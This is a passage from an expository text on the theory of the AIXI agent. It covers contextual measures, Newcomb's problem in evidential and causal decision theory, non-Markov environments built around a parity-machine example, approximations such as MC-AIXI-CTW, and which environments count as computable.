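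Conditional probability and the contextual measure give different numbers if the agent reacts to its rewards. Suppose an agent at the parity machine presses $\mathtt{b}$ first, then presses $\mathtt{b}$ again if it gets a 1 and $\mathtt{a}$ if it gets a 0. If this agent pressed $\mathtt{b}$ twice, its first reward must have been 1, so the conditional probability of that reward given both actions is 1. But the contextual measure gives it a probability of 0.1, and by the chronological condition the second action can't change this. An observer who knows the policy can infer the first reward from the second action, but the contextual measure uses that action only as an input.

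Hutter wrote in 2000, when he introduced AIXI, that its distribution is a probability distribution over percepts but not over actions. He gave this as one reason AIXI does not behave exactly like Solomonoff's predictor on pure prediction tasks, and as one reason it is hard to prove bounds on AIXI's errors.

### Stochastic environments as weighted deterministic ones

The previous section also described the parity machine as eight deterministic functions $q$, one for each string of bits, with weights $\mu(q)$. Hutter connects such weights to the contextual measure with the equation

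$$\mu(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:k})=e_{1:k}}\mu(q)$$

The sum includes every function that maps these actions to these percepts. For the buttons $\mathtt{abb}$ and the rewards 011, these are the functions for the bits 000 and 100, with weights 0.729 and 0.081, which add up to the 0.81 in the table. Each row of the table adds up to 1 because every function maps a given string of buttons to exactly one string of rewards, so its whole weight goes into one cell of each row.

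The one-step probabilities come from the functions still consistent with the history. After $\mathtt{a}0$, all eight functions remain, with a total weight of 1. If the agent then presses $\mathtt{b}$ and gets a 1, the functions whose second bit is 1 drop out, and the others have a total weight of 0.9. The probability of that reward was therefore $0.9/1$. This is an ordinary conditional probability, but it belongs to a distribution over functions, and the actions still have no probabilities.

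The weights contain more information than the contextual measure. Suppose a machine runs for one cycle and each of its two buttons gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The weights could be split equally between a function in which both buttons give the reward and one in which neither does. They could also be split equally between two functions in which exactly one button gives the reward, $\mathtt{a}$ in one and $\mathtt{b}$ in the other. The contextual measure is the same in both cases, and the agent could never tell them apart because it can press only one button.

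The extra information also doesn't change what AIμ does. By Hutter's theorem from the previous section, AIμ takes the same actions under both descriptions, as long as the equation above links them. Hutter calls the version with weighted functions "functional" and uses it for theoretical purposes, such as ranking agents by intelligence. He calls the version with probabilities of percepts "iterative" and uses it for explicit calculations.

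### Why the order of maximizing and averaging matters

The iterative version has to take its maxima and sums in the order in which the actions and percepts occur. Suppose we calculated the best expected reward at the parity machine by putting all the sums first. For each string of rewards, we would pick the buttons that make it most likely, multiply its probability under those buttons by its total reward, and add up the results. The string 011 would contribute $2\times0.81$ from the row $\mathtt{abb}$, the string 010 would contribute 0.9 from the row $\mathtt{aba}$, and so on. The sum would be 3.633, although the correct answer is 1.8 and the total reward over three cycles can't exceed 3. The sum is too large because we would be choosing different buttons for different rewards, as if the agent knew the rewards in advance, and adding up probabilities from different rows.

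Putting all the maxima first is the opposite mistake, because the agent has to fix all its actions beforehand, like the robot with two turns. This does no harm at the parity machine, since an agent that knows $\mu$ can work out the parity from its own button presses. But suppose the machine tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether to count one extra press of $\mathtt{a}$, and does not reveal the result. The first reward is then evidence about the parity. The best fixed plan for three cycles is to press $\mathtt{b}$ each time, which earns 1.5 on average. An agent that can react also presses $\mathtt{b}$ first. If it gets a 1, the count is odd with probability 0.9, and pressing $\mathtt{b}$ twice more earns another 1.64 on average. If it gets a 0, it does better to press $\mathtt{a}$ and then $\mathtt{b}$, for another 0.82 on average. Its average total is $0.5+0.5\times1.64+0.5\times0.82=1.73$.

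### A predictor that reads the agent's policy

The environment's inputs are the history and the current action. The policy is not one of them, which causes problems if something in the environment can predict the agent.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains \$1,000, and an opaque box contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the problem to study agents that are part of their environment.

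An environment $\nu$ can depend on the history in any way, so it can include predictors that learn from the agent's past actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions self-driving cars whose driving style human drivers anticipate. If the drivers know the style from watching the car, their knowledge comes from its past actions, which are in the history, so $\nu$ can describe these drivers. This argument doesn't cover drivers who have read the car's program, because they know what it would do in situations that have never come up.

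Newcomb's problem can also be given the right type, but in more than one way. The agent learns what was in the opaque box only after choosing, so the percept may depend on the action. Everitt and colleagues start from a joint distribution over the action, the percept and a hidden state $s$, here the contents of the box. It is a product of three factors:

$$P(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,P(e\mid s,a)$$

In the middle one, the agent's own action has a probability, which it never has in a contextual measure. Every action needs a positive probability, because otherwise the agent could not work out what taking it would imply. In their version, the box is full with probability 0.5. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. There are then two ways to get a function from actions to percepts:

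| How the agent treats its action | Chance of a full box if it takes one | Chance of a full box if it takes both | Expected payoff for one | Expected payoff for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence about the box | 0.99 | 0.01 | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |
| As an intervention from outside | 0.5 | 0.5 | \$500,000 | \$501,000 |

An agent that follows evidential decision theory uses the probabilities in the first row, $P(s\mid a)$, and takes one box. Under causal decision theory, the agent's choice can't affect what is already in the box, so it uses the second row, $P(s)$, and takes both. Both rows are environments under Hutter's definition, which takes the function as given and so doesn't determine which row is right. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Leonard Savage's classical decision theory, which also begins with a given distribution over outcomes for each action.

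Other versions of the problem do not fit the type. Suppose the agent sees the contents of both boxes in cycle 1 and chooses in cycle 2, and the predictor has filled the opaque box according to what the agent would do on seeing the million. The first percept then depends on the policy, which is not an input to $\nu$, and the chronological condition also prevents that percept from depending on the action in cycle 2. A predictor might also leave the box empty for any agent that chooses by tossing a coin. Describing this predictor requires the probabilities in $\pi$, but $\nu$ receives only the action the agent takes.

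Under this definition, an environment can contain a copy of the agent's program and run it before filling the box. For any one policy $\pi$, this gives an ordinary environment, $\nu_\pi$. However, AIμ compares policies while holding the environment fixed, and here a different policy would have led to a different environment. If the copy takes one box, the million is there. In that fixed environment, taking both boxes pays \$1,001,000, so AIμ takes both, and the copy's choice did not match the agent's. If the copy takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty, and taking both is still best. This is the only consistent outcome, and it pays \$1,000.

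A policy is called ratifiable if it is still the best choice in the environment that results from adopting it. Of the two choices in Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that agents which learn the values of actions can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may never reach the optimal one. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that instead judges each policy by its worst expected result over a set of hypotheses. It finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but so far handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

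One could also deny that there is a problem, since many philosophers think that taking both boxes is rational even though it leaves the agent poorer. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favored taking both boxes and 21.3% favored taking one. Everitt and colleagues reply that the goal is to get the most utility. They also argue that such predictors are realistic, since employers judge whether staff are trustworthy and parents guess what their children intend. If the agent is an AI, the predictor might have its source code. The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate either, since with the payoffs above, an evidential agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

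But treating actions as evidence can also lead to bad choices. In another of their examples, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and an agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting is pleasant and does not cause the infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. An evidential agent therefore leaves the kitten alone, missing the pleasure without lowering its risk of infection. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

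Over several cycles, evidential decision theory also has two versions. One treats only the next action as evidence, so it still yields a function of the history and the current action. The other treats the whole future policy as evidence, which adds the missing argument for $\pi$. The two versions disagree if the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before any kitten appears. An agent using the first version goes to the doctor. An agent using the second stays at home, because it would not pet a kitten and takes this as a sign that it is healthy.

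Meulemans and colleagues also start from a joint distribution, which they call a universe, and treat the next action as evidence. They consider two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects its twin to choose the same way, so it cooperates. Everitt and colleagues had pointed out that their causal graphs leave out this kind of connection between choices, because it is logical rather than causal.

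A joint distribution can also make it harder to learn about the environment, because a hypothesis gains or loses credibility based on how well it predicts the agent's own actions. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI with a universal joint distribution, in the environment where the reward equals the action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, its predictions never settle on this rule. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

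## Dependence on the whole history: no Markov assumption

An environment $\nu$ takes the whole history as input, so the next percept can depend on anything that has happened since the first cycle. Most work on reinforcement learning makes the simpler assumption that the last observation and the current action are enough to predict the next percept, which is called the Markov property. AIXI's definition does not assume this, which makes the theory more general but removes the basis of many standard learning methods.

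### Bandits, MDPs and POMDPs

Leike defines the standard classes of environment by restricting what $\nu$ can depend on. In a bandit there are no observations, and the next reward depends only on the current action. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where the agent chooses which machine to play and each machine's odds never change. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action. Researchers call the observations of an MDP its states, because each one contains everything in the history that matters for the future. A $k$-th order Markov process loosens this restriction by letting the next percept depend on the last $k$ cycles.

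| Class | Restriction on $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)$ |
|---|---|
| Bandit | equals $\nu(e_t\mid a_t)$, and there is only one possible observation |
| MDP | equals $\nu(e_t\mid o_{t-1},a_t)$ |
| $k$-th order Markov process | equals $\nu(e_t\mid a_{t-k}e_{t-k}\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1},a_t)$ |

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) also has states, but the agent doesn't see them. When the agent takes action $a_i$, the environment moves from state $s_{i-1}$ to state $s_i$ with probability $\nu'(s_i\mid s_{i-1},a_i)$. It then produces the percept $e_i$ with probability $\nu''(e_i\mid s_i)$. The probability of a percept sequence is a sum over all the paths that the hidden state could have taken:

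$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{s_1\ldots s_t}\ \prod_{i=1}^{t}\nu'(s_i\mid s_{i-1},a_i)\,\nu''(e_i\mid s_i)$$

Leike's thesis omits the sum, which matters only if the transitions between states involve chance.

In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) gives examples of several classes of environment. Chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy is an MDP, because the current position is all a player needs to know. Classical physics is roughly a second-order process, because it takes two consecutive snapshots to show how fast objects are moving as well as where they are. Leike's example of partial observability is a trip to the supermarket, where shoppers have to remember what they wanted to buy because they can't see what is missing at home.

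Each class contains the ones before it. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, an MDP is a first-order process, and a $k$-th order process is a POMDP whose hidden state is a record of the last $k$ cycles. But POMDPs with finitely many states still leave out some simple environments. Suppose pressing button $\mathtt{b}$ gives a reward only if the agent has pressed $\mathtt{a}$ more often than $\mathtt{b}$ so far. A very short program can compute this, but the difference between the two counts can grow without limit, so no finite set of states can track it.

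Other agents are another reason to go beyond MDPs. A learning agent does not have the Markov property, since its next action depends on more than its last percept. Leike concludes that the MDP framework requires the agent to be more powerful than its environment. An MDP could not contain a second learning agent unless the first agent could observe the second's memory.

### No fixed window is enough for the parity machine

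At the parity machine, $\mathtt{b}$ pays with probability 0.9 after an odd number of presses of $\mathtt{a}$ and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The machine has no observations, so if it were an MDP, $\mathtt{b}$ would have to pay with the same probability in every cycle. Looking further back doesn't help. For any number $k$, compare the histories

$$\mathtt{b}0\;\mathtt{a}0\;(\mathtt{b}1)^k\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathtt{a}0\;\mathtt{a}0\;(\mathtt{b}1)^k$$

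where $(\mathtt{b}1)^k$ stands for $k$ cycles in which the agent presses $\mathtt{b}$ and gets a reward of 1. Both histories can occur, and their last $k$ cycles are identical. The history on the left contains one $\mathtt{a}$, so the next press of $\mathtt{b}$ pays with probability 0.9. The history on the right contains two, so the next press pays with probability 0.1. In a $k$-th order Markov process these probabilities would be equal, so the parity machine is not Markov of any order. Both histories are $k+2$ cycles long, so it wouldn't help to let the probabilities depend on the cycle number either.

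The history on the right is possible but very unlikely. For $k=10$, an agent that presses the required buttons gets the rewards on the left with probability $0.9^{11}$, or about 0.31, and those on the right with probability $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. After ten rewards in a row, an agent that remembered only those ten cycles could therefore be confident that the count is odd. But if it had pressed $\mathtt{a}$ in all ten cycles, it would remember only zeros, whatever the parity was beforehand, and could not tell whether pressing $\mathtt{b}$ next would bring a reward.

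The parity machine is, however, a POMDP with only four states. In Leike's definition the percept depends on the new state alone, so the state has to record the last button as well as the parity:

| State (parity, last button) | Probability of a 1 on entering it | Next state after $\mathtt{a}$ | Next state after $\mathtt{b}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, $\mathtt{a}$ | 0 | odd, $\mathtt{a}$ | even, $\mathtt{b}$ |
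| odd, $\mathtt{a}$ | 0 | even, $\mathtt{a}$ | odd, $\mathtt{b}$ |
| even, $\mathtt{b}$ | 0.1 | odd, $\mathtt{a}$ | even, $\mathtt{b}$ |
| odd, $\mathtt{b}$ | 0.9 | even, $\mathtt{a}$ | odd, $\mathtt{b}$ |

The machine can start in either of the even states. If the percept could depend on the old state and the action, two states would be enough, because the machine would only need to store the parity. One hidden bit can thus make an environment depend on events from arbitrarily long ago.

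### Stationarity, observability and recovery

Researchers often combine the Markov property with three other assumptions. An environment is stationary if its probabilities don't change with time. Leike describes it as fully observable if the agent needs no memory to act optimally. It is ergodic if the agent can expect to get from any state to any other in a finite number of steps, whatever its policy. A weaker condition, weak communication, requires only that some policy gets it there. The parity machine is weakly communicating but not ergodic, because an agent that always presses $\mathtt{b}$ never changes the parity.

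Small changes to the machine show that these properties are independent of the Markov property:

| Machine | Markov | Stationary | Agent needs no memory | Every state reachable from every other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parity machine | no | yes | no | yes |
| The same, with a light that always shows the parity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $\mathtt{b}$ pays with probability 0.9 in odd-numbered cycles and 0.1 in even-numbered ones | yes | no | yes | yes |
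| With the light, but a second press of $\mathtt{a}$ breaks the machine for good, which the light also shows | yes | yes | yes | no |
| $\mathtt{b}$ always pays with probability 0.5, and the light shows the parity only after $\mathtt{b}$ | no | yes | yes | yes |

The machine in the third row counts as Markov if we allow its probabilities to depend on the cycle number. In the last row, earlier button presses affect the agent's observations but not its rewards, so the agent can simply keep pressing $\mathtt{b}$.

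AIXI does not assume that its environment is stationary, Markov or completely accessible. Hutter notes that even AIμ does without these assumptions. Leike describes the general case as a POMDP with infinitely many states and no guarantee that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also identifies dependence on histories as a difference between AIXI and standard reinforcement learning. Much recent theory still makes such assumptions. For example, the first theorem of *General agents contain world models* (2025) assumes a finite, stationary and communicating Markov process.

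### Treating the whole history as the state

Every environment is Markov if we call the whole history the state. The next history is the current one plus an action and a percept, so the current history and the action determine the probability of each possible next history. *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* (Hutter, 2003) mentions this reduction but calls it artificial, and Leike uses it to write any environment as a POMDP with infinitely many states.

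The trouble is that no state ever occurs twice, because the history gets longer in every cycle. In an ordinary MDP, planning and learning both benefit from the fact that states recur. Take the parity machine with the light, and suppose that a reward loses 10% of its value for each cycle the agent has to wait. The best policy is to press $\mathtt{a}$ if the light shows "even" and $\mathtt{b}$ if it shows "odd", so the values $V$ of the two states satisfy

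$$V(\text{odd})=0.9+0.9\,V(\text{odd})\qquad\qquad V(\text{even})=0+0.9\,V(\text{odd})$$

$V(\text{odd})$ appears on both sides of its equation, which gives $V(\text{odd})=9$ and then $V(\text{even})=8.1$. These values hold for every cycle. If the states are histories, the value of each history depends on the values of longer histories, which depend on those of still longer ones. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, points out that the original value never reappears in such equations. An agent with a finite lifetime can still calculate values backwards from its last cycle, but only if it knows the environment.

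Treating histories as states harms learning more. An agent that has pressed $\mathtt{b}$ a hundred times while the light showed "odd" can estimate the probability of 0.9 from its average reward, with a standard error of 0.03. If it treats each history as a separate state, it has only one result for each of a hundred states. The usual guarantees also become useless. Leike cites a bound by Auer and colleagues on the regret in an ergodic MDP, which is the difference between the best policy's rewards and the agent's. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound after $t$ cycles is proportional to $dS\sqrt{At}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $d$ the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. No agent can return to an earlier history, so $d$ would be infinite.

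In realistic problems, even individual percepts hardly ever recur. Hutter considers a lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles, in which an agent would encounter at most one in $2^{65504}$ of the possible action-percept pairs. He expects most camera images to occur only once in that time. The Markov property alone would therefore not be enough for counting to work, and practical methods have to generalize from similar states. An early success was the deep Q-network, published in 2013 and 2015, which used a neural network to estimate the value of each action in Atari video games. It took the last four frames as its state, which Leike says is enough to make most of these games Markov. It reached at least 75% of a human tester's score in 29 of 49 games.

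AIXI doesn't need histories to repeat because it doesn't estimate probabilities separately for each one. A single program can make predictions for every history. At the parity machine, the result of each press of $\mathtt{b}$ is evidence for or against a program that tracks the parity, no matter what came before.

### Replacing the history with a summary

Computing with all programs is impossible, so researchers have looked for summaries that keep more than the last observation but less than the full history. In feature reinforcement learning, which Hutter proposed in 2009 and called a scaled-down practical version of AIXI, the agent looks for a function $\Phi$ that maps each history to one of a small number of states. A good $\Phi$ keeps what matters for future rewards and discards the rest. For a bandit with unknown odds, a tally of past results is enough. For a POMDP with known probabilities,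 the agent can keep its current beliefs about the hidden state.

One version of the parity machine tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to count an extra press of $\mathtt{a}$. The agent's odds that the count is odd start at 1 to 1. They rise by a factor of 9 when pressing $\mathtt{b}$ earns a reward and fall by the same factor when it doesn't. Pressing $\mathtt{a}$ inverts them. The odds are always $9^n$ to 1 for some integer $n$, so $n$ summarizes a history of any length. The agent starts with $n=0$, adds 1 when $\mathtt{b}$ earns a reward, subtracts 1 when it doesn't, and changes the sign of $n$ after each $\mathtt{a}$. At $n=3$ the agent is already more than 99.8% sure that the count is odd, so it would lose little by keeping $n$ between −3 and 3, which takes only seven states. Hutter also suggests rounding the beliefs to keep the number of states finite.

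An agent that doesn't know its environment has to find $\Phi$ from experience. Hutter's criterion is the number of bits needed to write down the sequence of states and rewards, given the actions. If a sequence of $n$ symbols contains up to $m$ different kinds, he puts its length at about

$$n\,H+\frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$$

bits. The entropy $H$ is the average number of bits per symbol in the best possible code, and the second term pays for recording how often each kind occurs. A $\Phi$ with too few states makes the rewards look random, so $H$ is high. A $\Phi$ with too many states requires too many frequencies.

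For example, suppose that an agent presses the buttons of the original parity machine at random for 1,000 cycles and that all frequencies are typical. With only one state, half of the 500 presses of $\mathtt{b}$ are rewarded, seemingly at random, and the total is about 509 bits. With the parity as the state, each reward for $\mathtt{b}$ takes only 0.469 bits to encode. The total is then about 266 bits, even though the frequencies take up 23 more bits, so the criterion favors the parity.

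The agent can find the parity function only if that function is among those it considers. No function of the last $k$ cycles computes the parity, as proved above. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) discusses a broader class, finite automata that compute the next state from the current one and the new observation. A two-state automaton could track the parity if it also read the agent's actions. According to Leike, the search for a good criterion had still not succeeded by 2016.

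### How small the summary can be

In 2014 Hutter showed that the summary doesn't need to have the Markov property at all. It is enough to group together histories for which each action has nearly the same optimal value, meaning the expected discounted reward from taking that action and then acting optimally. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every environment there is an MDP with at most

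$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

states whose optimal policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the original environment. The bound is the same for all environments, however complicated. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, it is 9 million states. With ten actions it is about $6\times10^{34}$.

The parity machine needs far fewer states. With $\gamma=0.9$, the optimal values of $\mathtt{a}$ and $\mathtt{b}$ are 7.29 and 9 after every history with an odd count, and 8.1 and 7.39 after every history with an even count. Grouping histories by these values leaves two states, one for each parity.

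Grouping histories only because they have the same best action would not be enough. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent cares only about its next reward, and action α is the best choice in two different situations, earning 1/6 in one and 1 in the other. An agent that keeps choosing α ends up permanently in the poorer situation and earns 1/6 each time, while an agent that keeps choosing β spends half its time in each situation and averages 1/4. If we merge the two situations, β looks better than α.

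Hutter himself raises the objection that constructing this summary requires knowing the optimal values, and an agent that knew them could act optimally without the summary. He answers that, because of the theorem, a learning algorithm can search for states that represent the values well without checking whether they form an MDP. He also thinks this may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs often work in environments that aren't Markov.

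### An agent with a limited window

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes a more direct approximation of AIXI, an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. The agent writes the history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. To use a tree, the agent reads the string backwards, following the matching branches until it reaches a leaf, which gives the probability that the next bit is a 1. In an example from the paper, a string that ends in 10 leads to a leaf with probability 0.3, whatever bits come before.

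The agent can estimate these probabilities by counting, because short strings of bits recur. If it has counted $x$ zeros and $y$ ones at a leaf, it estimates the probability of a one there as $(y+\tfrac12)/(x+y+1)$, so nine ones and a zero give about 0.86. The agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$ and gives more weight to smaller trees, much as AIXI favors shorter programs. The number of trees grows roughly like $2^{2^D}$, but an algorithm called context tree weighting computes the average in time proportional to $D$.

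To choose an action, the agent simulates possible futures with its learned model. Treating histories as states is useful here because the agent can simulate the same future history any number of times and average the results, even though it can experience each history only once. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the values that the model implies.

The experiments used small problems, most of which hide something from the agent. In Tiger, for example, the agent has to choose between two doors, one with gold behind it and one with a tiger, and listening reveals the tiger's position with 85% accuracy. In the one-dimensional maze all observations are identical. The agent came close to optimal play in all eight of these problems:

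| Problem | Window in bits ($D$) | Approximate number of cycles in the window | Cycles of experience | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 32 | 11 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 9 | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 96 | 9 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 7 | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 24 | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe | 64 | 3 | 500,000 | 0.60 |
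| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 5 | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

A window of three cycles is enough for TicTacToe because the observation shows the whole board. In Extended Tiger, the agent has to listen while sitting and stand up before it can open a door. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, the average reward in Extended Tiger fell from 3.97 to −0.97, but the other scores changed little.

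They also tried a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. In the eight smaller problems, the agent did at least as well as two earlier algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever those algorithms could run. These results are now mainly of historical interest. According to Leike, neural network methods easily outperformed the approximations of AIXI by 2016.

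The window brings back the assumptions that AIXI avoids. Veness and colleagues argue that with a long enough life, their agent's average reward comes arbitrarily close to the optimum in stationary, ergodic environments that are Markov of some finite order, though they admit the argument isn't completely rigorous. The parity machine is not in this class. In practice, a 32-bit window would cover 16 of its cycles. An agent that pressed $\mathtt{b}$ throughout would see about 14 rewards if the count was odd and about 2 if it was even, so the window would be almost as good as knowing the parity. But Veness and colleagues warn that an agent needs prohibitive amounts of experience if only a large tree predicts well, and they considered real images and sound out of reach.

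### Recent work on history-based agents

Kim and Lee's agent AIQI keeps the full history. For each possible action, it predicts the discounted sum of the next $H$ rewards, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. The agent can't know the sum for a given cycle until it has received all $H$ rewards, so it inserts past sums into the history only at every $N$-th cycle, where $N$ is at least $H$. Each sum is then complete by the time the agent needs it. $N$ predictors take turns so that AIQI can make a prediction in every cycle.

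*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compresses the history into an internal state that the agent updates every cycle. Earlier methods often fixed the update rule in advance or trained it to predict observations. The paper derives a way to adjust the update rule and the policy together to increase expected reward. For the parity machine, the ideal internal state would be a single bit that flips whenever the agent presses $\mathtt{a}$.

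## Which distributions count as computable

So far an environment can be any function with the right inputs and outputs, and no program can compute most such functions. For example, a machine with one button might pay out with the same probability $p$ in every cycle. There is a different machine for each number $p$ between 0 and 1. Programs are finite strings of bits, so we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, but we can't list all the numbers between 0 and 1 this way, so there are far more machines than programs. Hutter requires only that some program can compute the true environment's probabilities.

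### A program that returns probabilities

An environment $\nu$ is computable if there is a program that takes a history $h$, an action $a$, a percept $e$ and a precision $\varepsilon$, and outputs a fraction that differs from $\nu(e\mid h,a)$ by less than $\varepsilon$. The same program has to work for every input, and it always has to finish.

For the parity machine, the program counts how often $\mathtt{a}$ occurs in $h$ and looks up the answer. It can ignore the requested precision because 0.9 and 0.1 are fractions, which it can output exactly. Suppose instead that $\mathtt{b}$ paid with probability $1/\sqrt2$ after an odd count. No fraction equals this number, but a program can output 0.7, 0.71 or 0.707, depending on the precision we ask for. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) calls a function "recursive" if a program can output its values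 exactly and "estimable" if a program can approximate them to any precision. Other authors usually call estimable functions computable.

Precision matters even to an agent that knows its environment. Leike shows that if the environment and the discounts are computable, a program can always find an action whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Finding the best action exactly is harder, because if two actions have equal values, even a million matching decimals don't establish that the next one will match.

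The parity machine shows that a computable environment can involve chance. An environment can also be deterministic without being computable. Suppose that the reward in cycle $k$ is 1 if program number $k$ eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. This environment involves no chance, but a program that computed its rewards would solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

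A computable distribution can produce an uncomputable sequence of percepts. If the rewards come from tosses of a fair coin, every string of $t$ rewards has probability $2^{-t}$, which is easy to compute. But each infinite sequence of tosses has probability 0, and programs can output only countably many sequences, so with probability 1 the coin produces a sequence that no program can output. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) treats a computable sequence as a special case, a computable distribution that puts all its probability on one sequence.

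The definition also sets no limit on running time. An environment that accepts the product of two large primes as an action and returns the factors is computable, and its program is very short because it can try every possible divisor. For a 2,048-bit number, this could take about $2^{1024}$ divisions. The encryption method RSA relies on the difficulty of this problem. Hutter uses RSA to explain why his theory separates the amount of experience an agent needs from the amount of computing. The rule for decrypting a message is short, so AIXI would need little experience to learn it, however long the rule takes to carry out.

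### Approximation from below

A function is lower semicomputable if a program can output rising lower bounds that converge to the function's value. The program need not output how close each bound is. The standard example is Gregory Chaitin's number $\Omega$, the probability that a universal machine eventually stops when its program is chosen by coin flips. We can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell}$ to a total whenever a program of $\ell$ bits stops. The total approaches $\Omega$, but we never know how many of the programs still running will stop later.

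We can compute an ordinary probability distribution to any precision if we have lower bounds that keep rising toward the true probabilities. Suppose we have lower bounds for the eight possible strings of three rewards after some fixed buttons, and the bounds add up to 0.97. The true probabilities add up to 1, so no bound can be more than 0.03 too low. As the bounds rise, their sum approaches 1 and this maximum error shrinks toward 0. Hutter concludes that every lower semicomputable measure is computable.

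Lower semicomputability therefore adds something new only if the probabilities can add up to less than 1. A chronological semimeasure is an environment that satisfies

$$\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\le\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$$

for all actions and earlier percepts. In a measure the two sides are equal. As an example, suppose that whenever the agent presses $\mathtt{b}$, a machine runs the program whose number is the count of $\mathtt{a}$ presses so far, and gives a reward of 1 once that program stops. If the program runs forever, the agent waits forever and never receives a percept. The probability of a 1 is then 0, and so is the probability of a 0. We can approximate these probabilities from below by starting at 0 and switching to 1 if we see the program stop, but we can't compute them.

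AIXI's candidates are all the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. They include every computable environment, along with many like this one that may stop responding.

### Why a program cannot list the computable environments

AIXI averages over its candidate environments, and even to approximate the average we need a program that lists them. No program can list exactly the computable environments, which is why they are not used alone as the candidates, although that would seem more natural. We can show that no such program exists by looking only at environments that ignore the agent's actions and return a single bit in each cycle.

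Suppose that a program could list all the computable measures on sequences of bits, $\mu_1,\mu_2,\ldots$ Give the $i$-th one the weight $2^{-i}$ and form the weighted average

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i 2^{-i}\mu_i(x).$$

This average would be computable, because we can reach any precision by summing enough terms. After ten terms, for example, the weights of the remaining terms add up to 1/1,024, so ignoring those terms changes the result by at most that much.

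We could then use $\xi$ to construct a sequence $z$ that it predicts badly. At each step, we compute the probability under $\xi$ that the next bit is 1, to within 0.05. If the result is 0.5 or more, we make the next bit 0, and otherwise 1. The bit we choose always has a probability of at most 0.55 under $\xi$, so the probability of the first $t$ bits is at most $0.55^t$.

But a program produced $z$, so the measure that gives $z$ probability 1 is computable and must appear somewhere in the list. If it is number $i$, it alone contributes $2^{-i}$ to the average, however long the sequence gets. For every $t$ we would have

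$$2^{-i}\le\xi(z_{1:t})\le0.55^t,$$

which is impossible, because $0.55^t$ shrinks to zero. If $i$ were 20, the contradiction would appear after 24 bits. The list can't exist.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use a sequence of this kind to prove that Solomonoff's distribution isn't computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used the idea in 1963, in a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's version of Putnam's argument, no computable predictor converges to the right predictions on every computable sequence.

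Leonid Levin showed around 1970 that the lower semicomputable semimeasures, by contrast, can all go on one list. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) shows that, apart from a technicality about the empty string, a semimeasure is lower semicomputable exactly when some monotone Turing machine generates it. Such a machine reads random bits and writes output that it can never erase. We can therefore list the semimeasures by listing these machines. We don't need to check whether each machine works properly, because one that gets stuck still generates a semimeasure, with some probability missing. Removing the faulty machines from the list would require solving the halting problem.

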